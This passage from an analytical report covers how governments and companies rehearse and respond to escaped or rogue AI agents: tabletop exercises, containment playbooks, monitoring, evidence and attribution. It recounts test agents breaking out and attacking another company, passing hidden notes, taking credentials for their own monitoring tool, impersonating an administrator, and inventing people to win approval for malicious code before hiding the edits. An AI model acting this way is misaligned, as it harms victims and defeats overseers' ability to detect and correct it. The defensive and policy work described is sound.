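Many players thought existing capabilities would not be enough to respond to such an attack. If a rogue agent was responsible, they thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. The players were reacting to a briefing in which the agents were already in systems around the world, so their pessimism is poor evidence of how hard real agents would be to stop. Because the script was fixed, they also could not find out whether a shutdown in the first turn would have worked.

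They prioritised three things the government should have before a crisis. One was the ability to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, so that officials could judge the threat, trace its source and develop countermeasures. Players noted that much of the necessary talent is at private AI companies and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. Hugging Face had trouble finding a model that would analyse its intruder's log, which gives this priority some support.

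The other priorities were a detailed response plan and infrastructure that could keep working through an attack, with secure communications and backups. The players wanted the plan to cover how to identify, track and shut down compromised systems. They thought the United States had not yet done the thinking needed for such a plan or built the means to carry it out.

The list is sensible, but most of it would suit any very large cyberattack. The players also did not have to pay for the items or choose between them. As with Hurricane Pam, agreeing on a list of needs is probably easier than funding it or setting priorities.

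### Why RAND accepts these limits

RAND's researchers had practical reasons for short sessions with a fixed script. Smith and colleagues think the US government is unlikely to deal with the effects of AGI mainly through policies made in advance, because those effects are so uncertain and could be so large. They expect policy to develop through crises, which makes contingency planning worthwhile. They chose the exercise format because it can help people explore a problem before anyone knows which factors matter. They wanted views from many kinds of people, so they made the sessions short enough to repeat often. A three-day exercise would probably have attracted few former deputy secretaries.

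The researchers also deliberately chose a loss-of-control scenario. They acknowledge that it is unclear how a loss of control would happen, but they thought the potential harm was large enough to justify studying it. An exercise that assumes AI agents have spread can still show what officials would want to know during such an incident, but not how likely the incident is.

Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, defends the exercises more broadly by comparing them to the feedback that keeps a machine under control. He argues that they supply structured feedback to an area of policy that is still largely speculative. The comparison is slightly flattering, because the exercises collect people's opinions about an invented event, whereas a thermostat measures the actual temperature of a room.

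Four runs is also few, and RAND changed the scenario and the options slightly between them. A later RAND report in the *Infinite Potential* series (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs with 119 participants. It uses a different scenario, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. More runs can show how consistently different groups reach the same view, but they are less useful for showing that the view is correct, because every group receives much the same briefing.

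The findings also depend on RAND's judgement. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then decided which issues had mattered most, partly by looking for needs that the players had only implied. Another team might have chosen different issues from the same notes. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also support research on catastrophic AI risks. It states that donors have no influence over its findings.

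RAND's plans for future runs would address some of these problems. Some players may have the rapid attribution that earlier players asked for, or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing their decisions with those of the first four groups would give much better evidence of a capability's value than players' requests for it. Other players may receive a ready-made playbook to criticise.

### A laboratory that may have lost control

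The other exercise on a loss of control began with much weaker evidence that anything was wrong. On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, held a simulation alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They later heard of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible discovery of AGI by China.

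Players in the Institute's exercise represented US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign actors, including China. This meant that a player could reply to proposals on Beijing's behalf, which was not possible in RAND's exercise. The teams had trouble deciding how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the problem and what the law allowed.

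Peter Huang, who took part, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. It seemed impossible to him to write one covering all the possible threats. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that existing ways of responding to crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of threats from AI.

That may be right, but the public account has few details to check it against. The Institute does not say how many people played, what they decided or where they disagreed, and it quotes only one of them. The scenario also contained so many problems that it is hard to tell which ones caused the difficulty. For example, a team that has just heard that China may have AGI could struggle even if the laboratory had everything under control.

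Its opening is nevertheless more realistic than RAND's. Its players, like OpenAI's staff, had to judge whether ambiguous early signs were serious, whereas RAND's players already had 26 deaths to deal with. The Institute planned to use the results in research on losing control of AI systems. Tkeshelashvili, one of the simulation's two hosts, later wrote about that subject with Verma and Kelly in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

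### Exercises in which AI is the victim, the fault or the weapon

Two years before the incidents at OpenAI, the US government was mainly rehearsing for attacks on AI systems. In June 2024 CISA held what it described as the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from agencies including the FBI and the NSA. The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving a system that used AI, and participants mainly discussed how they would share information and work together.

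CISA did not disclose the details of the simulated incident at the time. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, CISA told reporters that one thing it had learned was whom to contact at the companies when something went wrong, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. The separate investigations at OpenAI and Hugging Face later suggested that this modest result was useful. OpenAI had taken part in the 2024 exercise, but Hugging Face is not among the participants CISA named.

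A second exercise later in 2024 included companies that were adding AI to critical infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the companies tested a draft of the agency's collaboration playbook, and it provides scenarios from the series for others to use. Testing a draft with the people who would have to follow it seems more useful than asking them whether they would like a playbook.

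In the commentary *Thoughts*, josephtlucas, an early supporter of CISA's AI group, praised the first exercise but thought its question was too broad. He argued that companies may already have ways to share information but hold back because the risks seem greater than the benefits. The other participants may be a company's customers, suppliers or competitors. If he is right, a list of contacts will not be enough to get companies to share. An exercise could test this by giving a player embarrassing information and seeing whether the player passes it on.

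In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, uses a shorter format in which the AI fails without an attacker. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes a 60-minute role-play about a tool for detecting deepfakes (convincing fake videos or recordings). Officials are using the tool to judge a video with grave international consequences when a data scientist discovers that the tool is biased. The players must decide what to do before anyone fully understands the fault.

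Brennen reports no results from particular sessions. She mainly recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. She also wants organisations to decide in advance when they would watch a misbehaving system and when they would stop it. OpenAI's on-call staff faced much the same choice in June 2026 and let the tests continue.

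Brennen cites an analysis that supports rehearsing failures with no attacker. In-Q-Tel and a partner examined 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. But these included discrimination, unauthorised decisions and mistakes by users, and they predated agents like those of 2026, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a suspicious agent on a network has an attacker behind it.

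*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed them together. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using an invented AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government was partly to blame because it had funded the model.

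In the first turn, the government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. The second turn introduced an open-weight model that was just as capable and had few safeguards, so pressure on one company no longer helped. The scenario still involved criminal misuse, but the players' options would change in a similar way if an agent stopped depending on a provider and began running its own copy of a model.

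Shamir and colleagues found that players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding to it. The players wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand. RAND's American players had less reason to debate this because their scenario opened with deaths and a nationwide attack. The European officials also could not independently judge the model's risks and had to rely on its developer, which might have reasons to play them down. They disagreed about how widely to share intelligence, with options ranging from trusted allies only to potential adversaries as well.

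Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's answer in February that the AI risk register of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes loss-of-control scenarios. This does not show that anyone has rehearsed a response to them.

Exercises since the summer of 2026 have given AI a larger part, but mostly under human direction. US lawmakers considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan, as DiMolfetta reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). His account appeared on 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In November, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn added AI agents to Crossed Swords, an exercise in offensive operations, as Kovacs reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise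 Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026). The participants were learning to use the agents, so the organisers presumably did not plan for an agent to disobey.

Singapore's Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise in November 2026 came closest to the technical side of the problem. Defenders faced hundreds of AI agents that could take control of a simulated network within hours, as Kong reported in *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (2026). Because the exercise was live, its organisers could measure how long the defenders took to notice the agents and stop them. The number of agents is realistic, given that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents were presumably doing what the organisers wanted, and defenders could practise blocking them without having to work out which company owned them and whether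 that company knew about the attack.

### What the AI companies rehearse

The companies whose agents might escape also hold exercises, but very little about these exercises is public. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might come from a person misusing a model or from a group of agents that escaped from a test.

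Much of what Curi describes is preparation for the political consequences. The planners assumed that Democrats would be stronger after the November elections and would move quickly to shut down AI. The work focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

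The companies may also rehearse containment without it being reported, because a political reporter is less likely to hear about a security team's drill than about a discussion among executives. But the political exercises would not show whether staff could find and stop every version of a model.

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) sees the companies' planning as part of a long tradition of using frightening stories to influence policy. He traces the phrase "the day after" to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned the idea into a planning method in the early 1990s and later used it for an exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks. Lawson observes that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses.

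He also objects that journalists treat a scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that serious people would not otherwise worry about it. This is a fair warning about Robot Insurgency too, since RAND told its players that agents can take over factories, so the exercise is not evidence that they can. The Iranian example is less persuasive, because one scenario that did not come true is weak evidence about the value of preparing for it. Lawson himself thinks contingency planning is important and acknowledges that political scientists have been making wargames more rigorous.

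His criticism is strongest when a company uses an exercise to influence Congress but doesn't publish the results. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report might reveal weaknesses to attackers, and staff may be less candid if they expect the press to report their mistakes. But a company could publish a few measurements without revealing the scenario. For example, OpenAI took ten days in July 2026 to find and shut down the last version of the models involved. It could repeat that task as a drill and publish the new time.

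## What do published containment playbooks tell responders to do?

RAND's players wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. A written plan of this kind, which sets out who does what and in what order, is called a playbook. Several organisations have published advice on what a playbook for AI agents should contain, but most leave the steps to the reader.

The most directly relevant official advice is the October 2026 guide by NIST, NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the practices especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which closely matches the models in OpenAI's hacking tests in summer 2026. The practices may also suit companies that only use such agents,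 and NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation using them to adopt the practices.

Other plans are written for different readers. Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 covers catastrophes that would need a government response. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines what governments and AI developers would need before a loss of control. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published an approach to AI incident response for organisations that run AI systems. In May, CISA (2026) announced guidance on adopting agents, written with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The most recent advice is in CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a 30 November alert about attackers who use AI agents to automate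 stages of a break-in.

| Plan | Main readers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test capable agents | Common severity scores, left to future work |
| Gruetzemacher, May 2026 | Governments planning for catastrophes | Detection and verification |
| Somani and colleagues, July 2025 | Governments and AI developers | Recovery |
| Japan AISI | Managers, security teams and policymakers | Specific practices, which it does not try to list |
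| CISA and five partners, May 2026 | Organisations adopting agents | Response and recovery |
| CISA, November 2026 | Defenders of government and infrastructure networks | Details of the incidents behind the advice |

### Limits set before anything goes wrong

The agencies' first practice is to design and implement technical controls, most of which limit what an agent can reach. Operators should give each agent only the access its task requires and tell it clearly where the task ends. If the agent needs a network connection, its traffic should pass through a monitored gateway, preferably to a short list of approved destinations.

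Some of the controls address problems that OpenAI had just experienced. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible (machines that staff discard after a task) and want agents to communicate only through intended channels. OpenAI's agents had left notes for one another in a software store that outlasted individual runs, so discarding each agent's own machine would not have been enough. The agencies also ask operators to map and restrict the places where an agent could keep something running or send unauthorised messages, with particular attention to any route for copying a model's weights or running a model unmonitored. During an incident, the map would show responders where to look first.

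The other controls concern the response. An operator should write a control policy that sets out the intended response to each defined scenario, and build a way to enforce it automatically. It also needs a way to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. Both people and AI systems should test these controls by attacking them before the operator relies on them. The agencies would use AI systems for this only where a system that exceeded its task could not harm critical systems.

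The six-agency guidance of May gives ordinary organisations similar advice on prevention. CISA highlights its recommendations to limit agents' access and autonomy, manage their identities carefully, monitor them continuously and use several layers of defence. Following these should reduce the number of incidents, but organisations would still have to write their own instructions for the first hour of an incident.

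Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, suggests that organisations start by cataloguing the accounts, keys and permissions their software uses, tracing where its data goes, and documenting how each system fails. They can then draw up a decision tree showing what they could isolate without disrupting the business and the consequences of doing nothing. Amazon sells cloud services to many of these organisations, but they can follow this advice without buying anything from it.

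### Drills, severity and the decision to declare an incident

The second practice is to prepare the organisation and its staff, partly through drills and simulations. The agencies devote one sentence to drills and set no frequency, scenario or pass mark. They do extend the drills to recovery and reporting, which an organisation could easily neglect if it saw the exercise only as a test of shutting agents down.

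Other published advice is a little more specific about what to rehearse. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers define how staff should escalate a warning and test the process in regular exercises. CISA's November alert lists four kinds of playbook to rehearse, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026). They cover attacks on public-facing systems, compromised identities, misuse of the interfaces programs use to communicate, and leaked credentials. SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company has rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week. That test would be sensible for a company that relies on the same few people in every emergency. The volunteers who fought the Conficker worm doubted they could have fought two worms at once.

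The second practice also includes independent auditors and evaluators, and clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest judging severity by factors such as what the agent did and how badly it affected systems inside or outside the organisation. But each operator has to set its own thresholds, so two companies might rate the same escape differently, which could be awkward if it affected both.

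In 2025, Somani and colleagues found the same gap at a larger scale. AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

Gruetzemacher describes three severity classes mainly by the measures they would justify. Class 0 measures include closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automated kill switches. In Class 1, authorities might shut down networks or deny the AI system computing power, and regulators might order emergency shutdowns. Class 2 measures include cutting power and industrial production, and accepting catastrophic damage from doing so to prevent something worse. These descriptions help a government match its measures to the danger, but they are less helpful to an engineer who has one strange log entry and needs to know which observations put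 an incident in which class.

China's emergency planning is also incomplete. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that Chinese authorities are extending their four-phase system of prevention, warning, response and recovery to advanced AI, but are still developing concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning. The paper proposes filling the gap with the kind of safety policy that leading AI companies use, in which developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and apply safeguards planned for each capability level. Responders could not use these levels to tell when an incident has begun, because the levels only indicate how closely to guard a model.

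A single threshold for action would not suit every system, because the right threshold depends on what a pause and a real incident would each cost. Suppose pausing an agent costs *c*, letting a real incident continue costs *L*, and responders think the alert has a probability *p* of being real. On average, pausing is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *c*, which means *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If pausing a laboratory test costs $50,000 and a real escape would cost $5 million, staff should pause whenever they think the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the agent handles a hospital's bookings and pausing it costs $2 million, the threshold for the same $5 million loss rises to 40%.

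The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss. *L* is also hard to estimate because much of the damage may fall on other companies. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to wait too long. In an exercise, the facilitator could ask players to estimate both costs before the first alert arrives, then check whether their decisions match those estimates.

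### Watching the agents, and checking the monitors

The third practice is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the fourth is to validate and secure the monitors. Johnson reports that the agencies want testers to search for hidden messages between agents and for ways an agent might keep its access. The agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models.

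That warning conflicts with how the leading companies work. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that these companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this purpose, because there is too much data for people to read. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring. This seems right, but people would still see mostly what the AI monitors passed on to them. An operator could test this by planting a suspicious record and measuring how long it takes to reach a person.

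OpenAI's agents had obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring tool, so a playbook should include ways to check whether an agent has tampered with the monitoring, and list other records responders could use if it has.

According to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026), CISA's November alert advises outside organisations to collect their logs in a central place that attackers cannot alter. It also advises them to set alerts for bursts of activity, security tools switching off, and outgoing connections that a system does not normally make. CISA stresses that agents let attackers work faster and against more targets but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. The alert concerns agents that people have directed to attack, so these are not control incidents under the October definition, but a victim of a control incident would probably see much the same signs.

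Japan AISI links monitoring to the decision to shut down. It wants organisations to assess an AI system's observability (how well people can see what it is doing) and its controllability (how well they can contain it). An organisation that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary, as happened with the British hospital trusts that switched off their email during WannaCry.

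The Institute for Security and Technology's February 2026 report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly also focuses on detection and proposes warning indicators for a loss of control. It complements Gruetzemacher, who leaves out detection and verification. He argues that catastrophic events may often be easier to detect than smaller ones, and that a response should still work if detection is poor. Some automatic limits would still work, but a targeted shutdown is less likely to, because responders have to know what to target.

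### Cutting an agent off, or watching it first

The agencies' sixth practice is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to have shutdown policies for when to take a model or a test offline. Such a policy has to specify whether responders should stop an agent as soon as they see it or first watch it to learn what else it has reached.

Watching an intruder before acting can be reasonable. In 2020 CISA and its foreign partners published advice on common mistakes in responding to break-ins. Security Magazine lists several of them, including cleaning up affected systems too early, which can lead the intruder to change tactics. Blocking the intruder's computers in advance can also stop defenders from seeing what the intruder is doing, and resetting passwords may achieve little if the intruder has several sets of them. This advice makes sense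 when the intruder has another way in and will use it as soon as the first is closed.

*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA is now urging organisations to tighten access and authorise containment in advance. Speed matters because an agent can do a lot of damage while responders watch it, as the weekend break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Whether it is better to cut an agent off or watch it depends partly on who is responding. An operator that also hosts the model loses little by cutting its agents off, provided it stops every agent that shares the information, because it keeps the records of what they did. The choice is harder for a victim, which can't stop the model and may not have the operator's records. Watching the agent could be its only way to learn which machines are affected, but the victim bears the damage while it watches.

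As a compromise, a victim could immediately protect its most valuable systems and block large outgoing transfers, while letting the agent continue briefly on a less important machine. This requires staff to know how important each machine is. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos imagines somebody at a small water utility receiving an alert at 2 a.m. and having to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Thomas sells security for industrial systems, so he has an interest in the problem, but his example is realistic. An exercise at the utility could begin with that alert and no engineer present.

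Gruetzemacher makes the containment method depend on whether an incident is accidental or adversarial, but responders may not know which it is in the first hour. A playbook could begin with a brief automatic pause, which does fairly little harm in either case, and leave drastic measures until responders know more.

For the largest incidents, he would target what an AI system needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Containment must stop the system from operating freely but need not destroy it. Somani and colleagues, who are more cautious, think containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that ordinary security tools such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough.

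Cutting power to stop an AI system could also kill people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable. This is a good reason to estimate the damage before an exercise, since RAND's players had to discuss such measures without any estimates.

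### Keeping evidence while stopping the activity

The agencies' practices apply throughout an incident, so their numbering doesn't set the order in which responders should carry them out. The list puts the fifth practice, collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, before the shutdown, and Hale summarises the two as collecting evidence and "then" shutting down. Anyone who read this as a strict sequence might leave an agent running while staff copied files.

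Stopping the agent first can still destroy evidence. TechTarget, drawing on CISA's earlier advice, explains that cleaning a system before protecting its data can erase the contents of its memory. If staff turn a machine off in response to an alert, they may lose the list of running programs and any keys the agent was using. They can often avoid this by disconnecting the machine from the network but leaving it on. On a virtual machine, they can usually save a copy of the memory and disk within minutes. A playbook should specify who can do this at night, because an instruction to "preserve evidence" will not help someone who has never done it.

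Responders need a wider set of records for an agent than for a worm, because an agent might act differently if analysts ran it again. They would want the instructions it received, the model's outputs, the actions the scaffolding carried out, and any notes the agent shared with other agents. They would also need to know exactly which version of the model was running.

Discarding a single-use machine after each task also discards the evidence on it. An operator that follows the agencies' advice to use such machines and to preserve evidence therefore has to copy the records elsewhere first. CISA's earlier advice was to keep logs for at least a year. Anthropic found an April break-in only because it still had the records in July, and a company that deleted them after 60 days would have missed it.

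Responders also need to be able to analyse the evidence they collect. Hugging Face found that commercial AI models refused to analyse its intruder's log. SANS now asks companies whether they could switch mid-incident to a model they control, without having to buy one first. An exercise can easily check whether the players already have such a model.

### When systems are clean enough to restart

The seventh practice is for an operator to verify and strengthen containment before its agents resume work. Repairing the known fault may not be enough. After OpenAI restarted its agents in July, they soon found another route to the internet.

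Gruetzemacher's rule is that responders must eliminate the threat before they relax containment. The rule could be much harder to follow if an AI system resists, since the system might deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it.

SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. The second claim is much weaker, especially if the agent had access to the logs. To support the first, a company could compare its files with a copy made before the agent arrived and stored where the agent could not reach it. It would still have to replace passwords and keys, because an agent can use a stolen key without changing any files.

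An operator could also rerun the agents in a closed environment to test whether they escape, but a modest number of runs without an escape would provide limited reassurance. If 300 independent runs produce no escape, the true rate could still be about 1% per run, at 95% confidence. With 1,200 agents, about the number that used OpenAI's message board, that rate would mean about 12 escapes. The number could be higher, because agents that share what they learn are not independent, and one agent's escape may help others escape.

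Testing cannot eliminate the risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to know the risks beforehand. Executives can weigh the consequences for the whole company, but they may also be under the most pressure to restart. In an exercise, facilitators could give the chief executive a customer's deadline and a security report with one test missing, then ask what evidence would justify waiting.

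### What the practices offer to victims

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the agencies' approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells services for detecting and investigating break-ins to companies' cloud services, so he would benefit if potential victims spent more on their own defence.

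He is right that the practices mainly serve the organisations running the agents, for whom NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them. A company such as Hugging Face could act only on its own systems, so it could not have used most of the practices in July 2026. But victims do benefit if laboratories have fewer escapes and stop them sooner. It is also reasonable for a guide on training and evaluation to concentrate on the people who train and evaluate models.

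In addition to a notice to affected parties at the end, the agencies say operators should prepare a channel through which outsiders can report a control incident or send information about one. This could matter a great deal, since a victim may notice an agent before its operator does. Someone needs to monitor the channel at weekends too. An operator could test this by having someone outside the company report a suspicious connection late on a Saturday and timing how long the report takes to reach a person who can stop the agent.

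Victims also need their own plans. SANS asks whether a company's plan covers a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. Many existing plans probably cover a supplier that criminals have attacked, but not one whose own software breaks into the company's systems. The company would want the supplier to stop the agents, preserve its records and hand over a list of everything the agents touched, though the supplier's lawyers might object to sharing that list.

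Smaller organisations may not have enough people to carry out such a plan, and better guidance alone would not change that. In Zurier's article, Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, which sells security products, points out that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a few technical staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. He wants the US government to help fund shared monitoring and regional response teams, and to run exercises that test whether such organisations can keep essential services going during a break-in.

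## How would responders find out who or what is behind it?

A rural hospital can unplug a machine without knowing whose agent is on it, but it needs to know that before it can ask anyone to stop the agent at its source. Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident, and how sure investigators can be. Its methods are older than AI agents, and many rely on traces of human habits.

### The technical, operational and strategic levels

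*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels. On the technical level, investigators establish how the attack worked, including how the intruder got in. On the operational level, they combine these findings with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what abilities it required, and they compare rival explanations. On the strategic level, senior analysts and leaders ask who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Conclusions usually become less certain from the technical level to the strategic one, because log files can show how an intruder got in but rarely show a motive.

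Investigators get many of their clues from human habits. US prosecutors who charged five Chinese officers in 2014 noted that the hackers' control system went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. In a spying program called Careto, researchers found Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used in a post containing his real name. Attackers can easily fake working hours and language, so investigators use them mainly to support other evidence.

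The abilities an attack requires can also narrow the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan think few governments could have tested Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, because they would have needed the same rare centrifuges to test it on. In the hardest cases, investigators also need evidence from outside the network. American investigators traced a series of break-ins at US agencies in the late 1990s to the Russian government. They used intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, none of which a company would have if an agent entered its systems.

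### How investigators express confidence

Rid and Buchanan want investigators to use words of estimated probability, a practice they take from the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. The directive that now governs US intelligence analysis defines "likely" as 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. It also bars analysts from combining a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, since they may judge something likely on limited evidence.

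A victim might be almost certain how an agent got in, think it likely that a particular provider's model was involved, and have no idea whether anybody ordered the break-in. An after-action report that recorded only "medium confidence" would hide these differences.

Confidence in an attribution also depends on the investigators' time and skill, and on how careful the attacker was. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events may move faster than the investigation and that preconceptions can distort it. When Australia's first online census crashed in 2016, officials speculated about foreign espionage. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, investigators found after months of work that it was an amateur attack on a badly built system. Governments have improved since. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that they and others have attributed much of the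 significant activity, though he still calls the process tedious. Britain and the United States took more than seven months to blame Russia for NotPetya.

### What an agent's traces reveal

Identifying the model does little to narrow the list of suspects, because very different people use the same models. In November 2025 Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 targets. The group automated 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Just Security, a law and policy forum. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a lone operator who combined Claude Code with an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies. Claude models also broke into real organisations by mistake during Anthropic's tests.

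There is less evidence that the traces themselves look alike. Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, argues that AI removes the coding style, language and routines that investigators use to recognise people. Vectra AI, a security company, found few of the usual signs in the Hugging Face intrusion, with no persona and no team reusing its methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that only the intruder's speed and autonomy were new, and CISA has concluded much the same about attackers' AI tools. It is plausible that the traces look alike, but a proper test would require giving one model to several teams with different aims and asking investigators to tell their logs apart.

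Investigators may at least be able to recognise that the intruder is an agent. Hugging Face did so within days, and thought the software around the model resembled a tool for security research. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists, who thought the most useful signs of an agent were doing far more than a task requires and applying great skill to a trivial goal. The specialists gave little weight to activity at all hours because it is easy to imitate. The researchers had not validated these signs on real incidents. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used novel AI capabilities.

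An agent may also leave false clues without being told to. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. During testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several people to win approval for malicious code, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An investigator might reasonably have attributed either incident to a human fraudster, or taken the Cyrillic letter as a sign of a Russian speaker.

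To compare two explanations, investigators can multiply their earlier odds by the ratio of how probable the new evidence is under each. If activity at all hours is equally probable from a criminal's agent and from an escaped test agent, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the odds are four to one in favour of a criminal, and a provider then finds a matching session in a company's test account. If that finding is 200 times as probable with an escaped test agent as with a criminal's agent, the odds become 50 to one in favour of the test agent, a probability of about 98%. These figures are invented, but one good match in a provider's logs could plausibly outweigh all the evidence on the victim's machines.

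### Evidence split between victim and provider

The victim usually can't match an agent's activity to the customer account behind it. Chocron and colleagues point out that a victim can see what an agent did and which addresses it came from, while the provider's logs connect each request to a customer's account. The provider doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere, so it may not know which of its many sessions to examine. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence for days before they compared findings.

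Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server before OpenAI came forward, so Vectra AI's view that the source became known only because OpenAI did so is a little too strong. But a victim would be unwise to count on finding a clue like that.

Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place distinctive content where the agent will read it. The provider would then search its logs for that content within a short period. In their experiments, this found the right session almost every time when the operator wasn't trying to hide. For operators who rewrite incoming text, they developed a version that uses details the agent needs for its task. Both methods depend on the agent still being active and on investigators knowing which providers to ask.

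Bollinger and colleagues suggest finding the provider by looking for traffic to the few companies that host leading models. A victim could do this if the agent's scaffolding ran on the victim's machines, but probably not if it ran elsewhere.

Matching a session identifies an account, but the account may be stolen or registered under a false name. The logged inputs are more useful because they may include the task the operator set, which would help show whether anyone ordered the break-in. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider searches honestly, but in several of the 2026 incidents the provider was also the operator and would have been searching for evidence against itself.

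Human attackers can also be hard to identify, and ordinary investigations can handle individual cases, but AI agents may cause too many incidents to handle this way. Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), an article by the law and ethics professor Deven Desai, cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. Even if most prove trivial, investigators could not negotiate separately with a provider over each one.

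### When nobody gave the order

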